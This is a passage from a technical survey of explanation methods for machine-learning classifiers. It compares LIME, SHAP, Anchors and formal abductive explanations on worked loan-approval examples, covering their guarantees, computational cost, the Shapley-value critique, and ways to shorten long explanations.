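With the second background, it would stop earlier. Among applicants with savings, 96% also have a clean record or a permanent job, so "has savings" meets the target as a rule by itself. The classifier refuses the other 4%, so an applicant with savings and nothing else who relied on the rule would wrongly expect approval.

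Anchors also needs many samples when a rule's precision is close to the target. Distinguishing 96% from 95% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,500 samples. Finding no exceptions in a sample can't prove that a rule has none. If the classifier assigns 0.1% of matching inputs to another class, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | Does it sample? | What it guarantees |
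|---|---|---|
| LIME | yes | the best weighted linear fit to the sampled copies, for the chosen features |
| Kernel SHAP | usually | an approximation of the SHAP values |
| Linear SHAP | no | exact SHAP values of a linear score, if features are independent |
| Tree algorithm | no | exact values for the value function it uses |
| Anchors | yes | a precision of at least $\tau$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ |
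| Abductive explanation | no | the same class for every matching input |

SHAP values also have a mathematical justification. Lundberg and Lee list three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the values and the average output add up to the output for the instance.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is missing from the instance gets 0.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its value doesn't fall.

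They proved that only Shapley values have all three properties among attributions that assign one number per feature and add them up. LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy, as the output of 1.25 for the approved applicant shows. But the proof applies only after someone has chosen the output to explain and the value function, so it doesn't determine which SHAP ranking in the loan table to use.

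The three properties also don't make a set of features sufficient. For the loan class with the "half" background, adding the values of the payment record and the job to the average gives 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6, even though the classifier approves everyone who has both. The savings also get a value because they would have mattered if the features had been added in other orders, so the sum is guaranteed to equal the classifier's output only when it includes all the features.

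Explanations computed from a sample instead of the whole feature space can contradict each other. Suppose a sample contains only the approved applicant and an applicant the classifier refuses, who has a clean record, no job, no savings and a new account. In this sample, "has savings" is sufficient for approval and "no permanent job" is sufficient for refusal, but an applicant with savings and no permanent job meets both conditions.

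In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) proved that no method whose explanations only have to hold on a sample can always provide an explanation, leave out every feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary, and avoid contradictions all at once. Abductive explanations of different classes can't contradict each other, because an input that matched both would have to belong to two classes. Marques-Silva argues that methods without such guarantees are unsuitable for high-risk decisions, using the example of one explanation that fits both an approved and a refused loan.

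### Why LIME's results vary

LIME draws new random samples each time it runs, so two runs on the same instance can give different coefficients. When LIME explains the class in the loan case with equal weights, the correct coefficient for the account's age is 0. With 100 random applicants, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05, and with 5,000 by about 0.007. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

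Small errors can have large effects when LIME keeps only a few features. For the approved applicant of the loan tree, equal weights give coefficients of 0.75 for income, −0.25 for the loan and 0.25 for the guarantor. The last two are equal in size, so if LIME may keep only two features, it keeps income and either the loan or the guarantor, at random.

*S-LIME* (2021) demonstrated this instability by running LIME 100 times on a single case from a breast cancer dataset and finding that the five selected features varied between runs. The paper proposes a statistical test that keeps adding samples until the selection is stable. This can be too slow, because LIME spends most of its running time querying the classifier. *BayLIME* (2020) notes this, and adds that reducing the number of queries makes the results less consistent. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 samples to explain a forest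 of 1,000 trees in less than three seconds, but needed about ten minutes for a large image network.

Drawing more samples doesn't remove differences caused by LIME's settings. *GLIME* (2023) compared LIME's top features under different reference inputs, which supply the values for features that LIME switches off. Even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between the lists stayed below 0.7, where 1 means identical lists.

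LIME's coefficients also depend on the bandwidth. If LIME explains the loan class and divides an applicant's weight by four for each answer that differs from the instance's, the coefficients of the payment record, the job and the savings each fall from 0.5 to 0.32. If it divides by nine, they fall to 0.18. As the bandwidth shrinks further, they approach 0, because the applicant being explained would still get the loan if any one answer changed.

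In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the coefficients that LIME returns for linear functions of numerical features. LIME usually divides each such feature into bins and records only whether a sampled value falls into the same bin as the instance's value. They proved that, with enough samples, the coefficients settle near fixed values, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Features that the function doesn't use get coefficients near 0. For the others, the coefficient is the function's weight times a factor that depends on the bins, the bandwidth and the instance.

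These factors can differ a lot between features. For the function $10x_1 - 10x_2$, the two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the features have equally large weights. When Garreau and von Luxburg reduced the bandwidth from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. They also showed that the fitted model's output for the instance generally has an error that more samples can't remove. Their analysis assumes normally distributed samples and leaves out the Lasso step.

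LIME and SHAP can both give a score of 0 to a feature that appears in one of the smallest abductive explanations. Take the loan classifier that counts the account's age in years, and an applicant whose account is ten years old. As shown earlier, the age of this account appears in one of the smallest abductive explanations. Suppose LIME uses the bins 0–5, 5–15 and 15–20 years and samples evenly from each. Its coefficient for age compares the average age inside the applicant's bin with the average outside it. Both are ten years, so the coefficient is 0. Linear SHAP also gives age a score of 0 if the average account is ten years old.

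*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, a later paper by the same researchers, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), analyzes LIME's default settings. It confirms that LIME's explanations of linear functions are proportional to their coefficients. The researchers also found that LIME can produce misleading artifacts for models that divide the feature space into regions, as trees do.

### Sampled inputs that don't look real

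Changing features independently can create inputs that would never occur, such as an applicant who is 20 years old and has held an account for 30 years. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this by building a classifier that treats realistic inputs one way and artificial ones another. The explanations then mostly describe its behavior on the artificial inputs. The researchers built classifiers that based their decisions about real people entirely on race or gender, but LIME and Kernel SHAP could still present other features as the important ones.

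Comparing many samples with each other wouldn't reveal this, since they all have the same flaw. Changing only the suspicious feature of a real applicant is a more direct test, because if the class changes, that proves the feature is necessary, whatever LIME or SHAP returns.

### When exact SHAP values are fast to compute

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that, when features are independent, computing all SHAP values is about as hard as computing the classifier's average output. One direction of the proof is simple because the SHAP values add up to the instance's output minus the average, so anyone who has them can calculate the average.

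The other direction is more surprising, because the SHAP formula involves exponentially many sets. It only needs their totals for each size, however. With $m$ yes/no features, let $V_k$ be the sum of $v(S)$ over all sets of $k$ features. If the instance's answer to a question has probability $p$, raise this to $(p+z)/(1+z)$ for some positive number $z$, and do the same for every feature. The new average output $E_z$ satisfies

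$$V_0 + zV_1 + z^2V_2 + \dots + z^mV_m = (1+z)^m E_z$$

Using $m+1$ different values of $z$ gives $m+1$ equations, enough to find all the totals. In the loan case, the class depends on only three features, and their totals are 0.5, 2.25, 3 and 1, which add up to 6.75. With $z = 1$, the probability of each "yes" rises from 50% to 75% and the approval rate becomes 84.375%, which multiplied by $2^3$ also gives 6.75. Computing one feature's SHAP value requires doing this twice for the remaining features, once with that feature set to "yes" and once with it set to "no".

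*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) shows that this link with average outputs extends beyond SHAP to related ways of dividing credit.

Logistic regression turns a linear score into a probability. The average score is easy to compute, but Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the average probability is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are quick to check. SHAP values of the probability are therefore intractable in general, although a one-line formula gives those of the score.

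The difficulty of computing SHAP values also depends on whether they explain a model's score or its class. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, such as linear classifiers. If each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, SHAP values are fast to compute for the score but #P-hard for the class. As with relevance, table-filling is fast when the weights are whole numbers that aren't too large. A smallest abductive explanation is fast to find in either case.

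For independent features with few values, the costs compare as follows, with "hard" meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case:

| Classifier | SHAP on the score | SHAP on the class | Smallest abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | fast | hard | fast |
| Single decision tree | – | fast | hard |
| Many trees | fast if the outputs are added | hard | hard |
| Neural network | hard | hard | hard |

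Computing SHAP values for the predicted class is hard for linear classifiers because it requires counting the combinations of feature values that pass the threshold. In a decision tree, every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the average output is the sum of the leaves' outputs, each weighted by the share of inputs that reach it.

Dependent features make conditional SHAP much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that it is intractable even for a model that outputs one of its features, if the background is a naive Bayes distribution or a dataset. Interventional SHAP is easier because it ignores the dependence when it fills in unknown values. Marzouk and colleagues showed that it can still be computed quickly for linear scores, single trees and sums of trees, even with backgrounds that allow many kinds of dependence. It is hard to compute for forests that vote. Marzouk and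 colleagues also proved that even baseline SHAP, the simplest kind, is hard to compute for neural networks.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends exact computation of SHAP values to tensor trains, a more expressive family of models built from chains of small arrays. With enough parallel processors, the computation time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the model's size. The paper also identifies width as the main obstacle to computing exact SHAP values for neural networks with two-valued weights.

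## Checking an attribution against the classifier

The top features in a LIME or SHAP explanation aren't necessarily sufficient for the prediction. But someone who reads that a clean payment record and a permanent job contributed most to an approval may assume that these two features guaranteed it. Anyone with access to the classifier's internals can test this assumption as in the simple recipe, by checking whether any input with the same two values gets a different class.

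### How to check and repair an explanation

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues built a procedure around this question. It starts from an Anchors rule or from the top few features of an attribution:

1. Fix these features, free all the others, and look for an input with a different class.
2. If there is one, the features are not sufficient, and the input is a counterexample to show the user. To repair the explanation, fix all of the instance's features and run the simple recipe, trying first to free the features that the explanation left out.
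3. If there is none, the features are sufficient. To remove any spare ones, run the recipe on these features alone.

A feature is easiest to free while most of the others are still fixed, so testing the original features last in step 2 gives them the best chance of staying in the explanation. The result may still differ from the original more than necessary, because finding the repair with the fewest changes is much harder.

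For the linear loan classifier, SHAP ranks savings first for the class when few applicants in the background have savings. Savings alone are not sufficient, because an applicant with only savings scores 2 and is refused. The repair frees the payment record and the age of the account but has to keep the job, so it ends at "permanent job, savings". LIME's top three features for the score are the payment record, the job and the savings. Together these are sufficient, but one is unnecessary. Freeing the lowest-ranked feature first removes the savings and leaves "no missed payment, permanent job".

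A repair can also drop features. The faulty Anchors rule for the pit viper was "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". The classifier uses only seven of the animal's features, which don't include hair or teeth, so Anchors must have picked these two by chance or because they correlate with other features in the data. The repair dropped both, kept milk and fins, and added four more features, including the tail. The toad that was the counterexample to the rule has no tail and is not venomous. "Venomous" would have worked instead of the tail, because either one keeps the score for "reptile" above the score for "amphibian".

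### How often LIME and Anchors pass the check

Ignatiev and colleagues ran the procedure on five datasets about income, loans, credit risk and reoffending. For each dataset, they trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class and at most three tests per path, then explained every distinct instance, 15,467 across the five datasets. LIME requires the number of features to return as an input, so they set it to the size of an abductive explanation they had already computed.

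| Dataset | Tool | Not sufficient | Sufficient, with spare features | Abductive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | LIME | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| | Anchors | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% |
| Bad loans | LIME | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| | Anchors | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Reoffending (North Carolina) | LIME | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| | Anchors | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | LIME | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
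| | Anchors | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% |
| German credit | LIME | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| | Anchors | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Much of the difference between datasets comes from how many features it takes to guarantee a prediction. On the bad-loans data, the repaired or trimmed explanations have 1.4 features on average, so one feature is often enough, and Anchors usually finds it. On the German credit data, Anchors' rules have 2.2 features on average, while even the smallest abductive explanations average 6.3 and never have fewer than three, so a rule with two features could not have passed the check.

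This does not explain LIME's errors, because LIME was set to select a number of features known to be enough. In most cases, it selected the wrong ones. When its selection was sufficient but included unnecessary features, an even shorter explanation existed.

The check took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds per instance on four datasets and 1.33 seconds on the German credit data. Repairs took less than half a second on those four datasets and 8.26 seconds on the German credit data. LIME took 0.28 to 0.64 seconds to produce an explanation, so there is little reason to skip the check for models of this size. Larger models could take far longer, since the check is hard in general for boosted trees.

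### Whether sufficiency is a fair standard

A single counterexample anywhere in the feature space is enough to fail the check, even if no real applicant will ever look like it. Anchors searches for rules that reach a chosen precision on the inputs it samples. In the background where few applicants have savings, the rule "has savings" has a precision of 96%, which meets a target of 95%, but it fails the check. If each answer is "yes" half the time, the rule "no missed payment" has a precision of 75% and also fails. A table of failures therefore can't show how misleading the rules were.

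Measuring a rule's precision requires counting its counterexamples. A model counter, which is a program that counts the solutions of a formula, can count how many inputs match the rule and how many of those get the predicted class. Dividing the second count by the first gives the rule's true precision if all combinations of feature values are equally likely. Counting solutions is harder than finding one, but an approximate count can be accurate enough to distinguish 96% precision from 75%.

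The fairest test of Anchors is the true precision of its rules, because it is designed to find rules with high precision. For LIME, the check tests only one reading of the explanation, that the top features guarantee the class. If the check fails, that reading is wrong, but the coefficients may still be right. For example, if LIME explains the score of the linear loan classifier, it correctly gives the payment record the largest coefficient, even though the payment record alone doesn't guarantee the class.

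Marques-Silva and colleagues used a less strict standard in 2020 for naive Bayes classifiers. They listed all the abductive explanations of a prediction, counted how often each feature occurred, and compared the most frequent features with the ones Anchors and SHAP picked. For Anchors, they used as many frequent features as the rule had conditions, and for SHAP they compared the top five. On an income dataset and a spam dataset, both tools usually picked many of the frequent features. But in more than 2,000 instances, the Anchors rule contained none of them, and the researchers consider such a rule less trustworthy.

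They call their measure heuristic, and it can give a perfect explanation a low score. Suppose the drops of five features in a linear classifier are 5, 3, 2, 2 and 2, and the drops of the fixed features must add up to more than 4. The first feature alone is then the smallest abductive explanation, but it occurs in no other explanation, while the second feature occurs in three. An Anchors rule containing only the first feature would have a precision of 100% but no overlap with the most frequent feature. Checking directly whether each of the 2,000 rules is sufficient would have been a better test, and for a naive Bayes classifier each check takes only one sum.

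### Why an irrelevant loan gets a negative score

If each answer is "yes" half the time, SHAP gives the outstanding loan of the loan tree's approved applicant −1/12, although the loan is irrelevant to the approval. The table shows how the approval rate changes when the loan becomes known:

| Already known | Rate before | Rate after | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3/8 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 1/3 |
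| income | 3/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/6 |
| guarantor | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| income and guarantor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

The weighted average of the changes is −1/24 − 1/24 = −1/12.

The loan lowers the rate only while the guarantor is unknown. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out the general reason in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. Once the known features guarantee the prediction, the expected output equals the prediction, and learning another feature can't change it. A SHAP value therefore comes entirely from sets of features that don't guarantee the prediction.

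In this case, the negative value does little harm to someone who looks only at the top two features, income and guarantor. Together they pass the check, and neither would pass it alone.

### When an irrelevant feature comes first

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023; revised version in *Communications of the ACM*, July 2024) presents a worse case. Its classifier has four yes/no features and works like this invented rule. A lender sends an application to a human if the applicant is a new customer and has failed exactly one of three checks. The computer handles all other applications.

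The computer handles the application of a new customer who has passed all three checks. The only abductive explanation is that the customer passed all three. Whether the customer is new is irrelevant, because nobody who passes every check goes to a human. But with "human" coded as 1 and uniform, independent features, being new gets a SHAP value of 0.172, which is larger in magnitude than the −0.120 for each passed check.

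Being new gets such a large value because existing customers never go to a human, so learning that the customer is new doubles the rate of human review from 3/16 to 3/8. A passed check can raise or lower the rate. If nothing else is known, it raises the rate from 3/16 to 1/4, because exactly one failure is more likely among the two remaining checks than among three. If the applicant is known to have passed the other two, it lowers the rate to zero. These effects partly cancel out, so a passed check gets a smaller value.

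The check-and-repair procedure detects this because "new customer" is not sufficient for the prediction. The repair has to hold all three checks fixed. It can then let "new customer" vary, so the repaired explanation doesn't include the feature SHAP ranked first.

Marques-Silva and Huang argue that being new is irrelevant whatever the sign of its attribution, because it neither keeps the result in place nor helps to change it. The sign does set it apart in this example, where it is the only feature with a positive attribution. However, they also found functions in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

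SHAP can also assign 0 to a relevant feature. An example by Huang and Marques-Silva corresponds to a lender who requires a clean record from homeowners and a guarantor from everyone else. An applicant who owns a home and has both a clean record and a guarantor gets the loan. Owning a home is relevant because it appears in one of the two abductive explanations, "homeowner, clean record" and "clean record, guarantor", but its SHAP value is 0. Learning that the applicant owns a home raises the expected approval rate by 1/4 if only the clean record is already known and lowers it by 1/4 if only the guarantor is, and these two changes cancel.

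### How common such cases are

Marques-Silva and Huang computed the exact Shapley values for 65,534 classifiers, which is every classifier with four yes/no features and two classes except the two that always give the same answer.

| What happens for at least one instance | Share of classifiers |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
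| A relevant feature gets 0 | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all others | 1.90% |

These figures count a classifier if even one of its sixteen instances shows the problem, so they make the problem look more common than it is. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of the roughly one million instances, and ranks first in 0.16%. The list also gives every possible function the same weight, and most of them look nothing like a classifier that someone would train. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones however many features there are, but does not determine how the functions where this happens are distributed.

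Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes/no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of instances, depending on the dataset, and in more than half of instances for three of the datasets. Although the trees were trained on data, several of the datasets are puzzles built from logical rules. The highest share came from mux6, where some features determine which other feature decides the class. The homeowner rule is a smaller version of the same puzzle, so mux6 is especially likely to produce such cases.

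On the same six datasets, the SHAP software ranked the features in the same order as their exact Shapley values for only 113 of 3,200 instances (3.53%). In about 30% of instances, it put more than eight pairs of features in the wrong order. The software used inputs sampled uniformly from the feature space as its background, to match the background for the exact values.

Matching the whole order is a demanding test, because ten features form 45 pairs and swapping two nearly equal values counts as much as swapping the most and least important features. But the results mean that two errors can add up in practice, since the exact values may rank an irrelevant feature too high for the user's purpose and the software may then not reproduce the exact ranking.

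### The reply that SHAP answers another question

SHAP measures a feature's average effect. The outstanding loan's negative value reflects the fact that the loan tree approves 25% of applicants who have a loan and 50% of those who don't. A lender who wants to know which facts generally count against applicants needs this information, but the abductive explanation omits it.

The same goes for near misses. In one instance of the xd6 dataset, Huang and Marques-Silva found two irrelevant features that outranked six relevant ones. The dataset's rule gives a positive result when all three features in any of three groups are present. This instance has two features from the second group and no others, so the result is negative. The two features are irrelevant to that result because removing them wouldn't change it. But they leave the instance one feature short of a positive result, so an average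 over possible inputs rightly counts them in favor of one.

The critics also quote the guarantee in an early paper on Shapley explanations that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Mathematically, this guarantee covers features that never change the expected output, whatever else is known. When SHAP explains the class in the linear loan classifier, the age of the account is such a feature, and it gets 0. The outstanding loan isn't, because it changes the decision for applicants without a guarantor. SHAP satisfies this mathematical property, but someone who reads "the prediction" as this applicant's prediction would expect the guarantee to cover more features.

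Relevance is also an imperfect measure of importance, because a single unlikely combination of feature values can make a feature relevant. Debt becomes relevant in this way if the lender sets no upper limit on it. A SHAP value based on realistic debts could be close to zero, which would better describe debt's usual effect.

*We need to explain our explanations* generalizes this reply. It brings the existing versions of Shapley values into one framework, shows that different valid settings correspond to different questions, and proposes that an explanation should come with a card stating which settings produced it. In another defense, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* argues that methods such as SHAP are worth using even though nobody has defined a perfect attribution. That may well be true, but it doesn't help someone decide whether a particular SHAP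 value answers their question.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, concede that one might not mind if two measures of importance disagree. They respond with a result about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the classifier changes its prediction. They prove that an adversarial example that changes as few features as possible never changes an irrelevant one. If an adversarial example does change an irrelevant feature, one can undo that change, and perhaps some others, and still get a prediction that differs from the original.

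The theorem shows why relevance is useful. If the refused applicant in the xd6 example wants to know what to change, they need not consider the two documents they already have. The theorem is less useful as independent evidence against SHAP, because it restates what irrelevance means. A minimal set of changes that alters the class is by definition a contrastive explanation, and an irrelevant feature is one that occurs in no contrastive explanation. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP fails to measure what it is meant to measure.

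### Two models with the same SHAP values

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives two further examples in which the only relevant feature gets a SHAP score of 0. The first is a tree that predicts one of four classes, coded as 0, 1, 4 and 7. SHAP averages these codes, so class 7 counts seven times as much as class 1. Coding the predicted class as 1 and all other classes as 0 instead gives the relevant feature a score of 1/2 and the other two features 0. The example therefore mainly shows that class labels should not be averaged.

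The second example is harder to dismiss because its output is a real quantity. In an invented version, a model predicts the yearly return on an investment. A fixed contract returns 1%, while a variable contract returns 1.5% in a good year and −0.5% in a bad one. If all four combinations of contract and year are equally likely, the average return is 0.75%.

A fixed contract returns 1% in any year. Yet for a fixed contract in a good year, the contract gets a SHAP value of 0 and the good year gets 0.25. Learning that the contract is fixed raises the expected return by 0.25 points if the year is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 points if the year is known to be good, and SHAP averages these two changes to 0. An investor who took the SHAP values literally would credit the year for a return that the contract alone guarantees.

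Now compare a second model, which ignores the contract and predicts 1% in a good year and 0.5% in a bad one:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, good year | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed, bad year | 1% | 0.5% |
| Variable, good year | 1.5% | 1% |
| Variable, bad year | −0.5% | 0.5% |
| Average | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| SHAP value of the contract | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value of the good year | 0.25 | 0.25 |

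For the fixed contract in a good year, the two models have the same prediction, the same average and the same SHAP values. In the first model, only the contract matters to this prediction, and in the second, only the year does. So an investor can't work out from these numbers which feature could change the prediction. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because the SHAP values are already exact.

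SHAP values are easier to interpret when you already know something about the model. For a linear score with independent features, a nonzero value means that the feature has a nonzero weight, and its sign shows the direction in which the feature moved the score from the average. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) describes this as a general problem. Explanation methods have useful guarantees in simple settings, where people hardly need them, but the guarantees available for deep neural networks with many features are of little use.

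### Corrected SHAP scores

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. The group has since narrowed its criticism. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) looked for ways to modify the scores. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue that Shapley values can still be used for explanation if they are defined differently for that purpose. By July 2026, Marques-Silva was presenting the work under the heading "From SHAP to nuSHAP" in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

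The correction keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the expected output with a value function based on formal explanations. A simple one gives a set of features 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, as in the comparison with a coalition of voters. Applied to the examples above, it gives:

| Prediction | SHAP values | Scores based on sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Loan tree, approved applicant | income 5/12, guarantor 7/24, loan −1/12 | income 1/2, guarantor 1/2, loan 0 |
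| New customer who passed all checks | new 0.172, each check −0.120 | new 0, each check 1/3 |
| Homeowner with a clean record and a guarantor | record 3/8, guarantor 1/8, home 0 | record 2/3, guarantor 1/6, home 1/6 |
| Fixed contract in a good year | contract 0, year 0.25 | contract 1, year 0 |

With this value function, an irrelevant feature always gets a score of 0, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. A relevant feature always gets a positive score, because it completes at least one abductive explanation and adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so none of its contributions are negative.

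These scores can take a long time to compute. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva noted that any score that is zero exactly for the irrelevant features also identifies the relevant ones. Such a score therefore can't be fast to compute for classifiers where relevance is hard to decide, such as linear classifiers and many decision graphs. For linear classifiers, the sufficiency scores are the Shapley values of a weighted vote. Létoffé and colleagues cite a proof that computing these values is #P-complete, although table-filling can help here too.

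The corrected scores also lose information that SHAP provides. They have no negative values, so they can't show that a loan usually counts against an applicant. They depend on the limits of the feature space instead of a background distribution. For the approved applicant who owes $5,000, debt has a sufficiency-based score of 0.13 if the debt limit is $20,000. If the limit is $100,000, the score rises to 0.47, the highest of all the features, even if hardly anyone owes that much.

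### What is still in dispute

Both sides can accept the calculations showing that the outstanding loan lowers the average approval rate but has no part in guaranteeing or changing this applicant's approval. They disagree about which of these facts a feature's "importance" should reflect when a bank or hospital explains a single decision.

Which explanation is more useful depends on what the person wants to do. A refused applicant who is deciding what to change should ignore irrelevant features, and SHAP values don't identify them. An analyst who compares an applicant with the rest of the population needs each feature's average effect, which a set of sufficient features doesn't give. If both purposes matter, one can report the SHAP values and mark the features that are irrelevant to the decision. Identifying those features is quick for a decision tree.

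Marques-Silva and Huang also predict that SHAP will lead people in high-risk settings to focus on unimportant features and overlook important ones. Their experiments compare SHAP scores with formal explanations and involve no human participants, so they show that the scores can support a wrong conclusion, but not how often people draw it.

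## When a formal explanation is too long

An abductive explanation must hold for every input in the feature space, however unlikely, so it can need many features. A loan applicant may not be able to use a correct explanation with thirty conditions. A lender can set LIME to return five features, but the length of an abductive explanation depends on the classifier and the instance.

The researchers who developed formal explanations acknowledge that these can be too long. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* calls size one of the most visible limitations of the formal approach. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) write that explanations can be "well beyond the cognitive limits of human decision makers". Papers in the field usually put this limit at seven features, plus or minus two, citing a 1956 paper by the psychologist George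 Miller that wasn't about classifiers.

### How long the explanations are

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* reports average lengths for three kinds of classifiers:

| Classifier | Dataset with the shortest | Dataset with the longest |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees (7 datasets) | 4.4 features (skin diseases) | 8.2 features (letter recognition) |
| Naive Bayes (10 datasets) | 4.2 features (an artificial puzzle) | 12.2 features (chess endgames) |
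| Decision graphs (6 datasets) | 3.0 features (an artificial puzzle) | 8.0 features (lending) |

Some explanations are longer than these averages suggest. The longest for each of the seven trees had between 11 and 14 features. The lending graph uses only nine features, so an explanation with eight of them repeats almost the whole application.

For naive Bayes, the average explanation had between 10 and 12 features on each of the four datasets with more than 20 features, and fewer than seven on each of the other six. The four are probably only two datasets, each listed under two names, so they are weak evidence about larger inputs. The explanations that Fernandes and Rocha computed for images of handwritten digits were much longer, with hundreds of pixels on average.

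The objection therefore applies much more to classifiers with hundreds of features, whose explanations can be unreadable, than to those with a dozen or so. With a dozen features, a typical explanation is short enough to read, though it may include nearly all of them.

### What makes them long

A formal explanation can be too long because the instance lies close to the decision boundary. Suppose a lender rates applicants from 0 to 10 on five features and approves those with a total above 25. For an applicant with five 10s, any three ratings guarantee approval, since they add up to 30. An applicant with five 6s also gets the loan, but four ratings add up to only 24, so the explanation needs all five.

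Explanations are also long when many features have similar weight. If a classifier approves applicants with at least eleven "yes" answers out of twenty, every explanation of an approval has eleven features, even for an applicant who answered "yes" to all twenty. Choosing a different explanation therefore doesn't give a shorter one.

The third cause is a feature space that contains impossible inputs. The explanation has to rule out every input that the classifier would put in another class, including inputs that can't occur. For example, if the upper limit on debt is unrealistically high, every explanation may have to include debt.

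A better description of the feature space removes only this last cause. The other two come from the classifier and the instance. If even a smallest explanation is too long, the only way to shorten it is to weaken the guarantee.

### Asking for a smallest explanation

A long formal explanation can sometimes be replaced by a shorter one that keeps the full guarantee. For example, the applicant refused by the loan tree has one explanation with two features and another with only one. The greedy algorithm quickly finds a smallest explanation for a linear classifier, but finding one for a decision tree is NP-hard.

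In practice, searching for a smallest explanation shortened explanations very little. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* compared smallest explanations with those from the simple recipe, which tried to free the least important features first. Their average lengths differed by at most 0.1 features on all thirteen tree and graph datasets. For trees, the recipe took at most 0.01 seconds per explanation on average, while finding a smallest one took 0.35 to 16 seconds.

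### Ruling out impossible inputs

In the loan tree example, the explanation for the approved applicant was "income verified, guarantor". Suppose the lender accepts a guarantor only after verifying the applicant's income. Then "guarantor" is enough, because everyone with a guarantor also has a verified income, and the tree approves everyone with both.

Let $C(\mathbf{x})$ mean that the input $\mathbf{x}$ satisfies the constraints. A set of features $X$ is now sufficient if

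$$\forall \mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{F}: \Big[C(\mathbf{x}) \wedge \bigwedge_{i \in X} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \kappa(\mathbf{x}) = c$$

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, arrived at this definition by treating the class of an impossible input as irrelevant. They point out that a small change to the definition, counting impossible inputs as refusals, makes the explanation of an approval longer rather than shorter, because the explanation must also prove that the input is possible.

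They also proved that every ordinary abductive explanation contains one that holds under the constraints. Using the constraints therefore never makes the shortest explanation longer, and can make it much shorter. If one feature implies all the others, that feature alone can replace an explanation that lists every feature.

In a case study, Gorji and Rubin built a tree from data on 6,945 patients with head injuries to predict whether a patient will have a good outcome. They split each category into yes/no columns. For one patient, the path had five conditions and the ordinary explanation had four: not in age group 6, not in age group 7, a certain motor score and a certain pupil reaction. Since a patient belongs to only one age group, "age group 1" can replace the first two conditions, which leaves three.

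The shorter explanation covers fewer patients, so it isn't clearly better. It is also no shorter if age counts as a single feature, since both versions then use age, motor score and pupils.

#### Finding the constraints

If the constraints aren't already known, someone has to find them. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) extracted them from training data in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. Their program treats each feature in turn as the class to predict and looks for short rules that do so without exception in the data, such as "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". It then gives these rules to the solver that computes the explanations.

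The networks are binarized, meaning their weights and the outputs of their inner neurons take only two values. On four datasets, the average size of a smallest abductive explanation changed as follows.

| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Binarized neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 7.5 → 3.7 | 5.0 → 2.8 | 7.5 → 3.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5.7 → 3.7 | 3.9 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 2.8 |
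| Lending | 5.3 → 4.3 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 4.4 → 2.5 |
| Reoffending (recidivism data) | 9.5 → 5.6 | 6.0 → 4.0 | 7.0 → 4.0 |

The full guarantee still holds for every input that obeys the rules. In individual cases on other datasets, the smallest explanation shrank from as many as 17 features to two.

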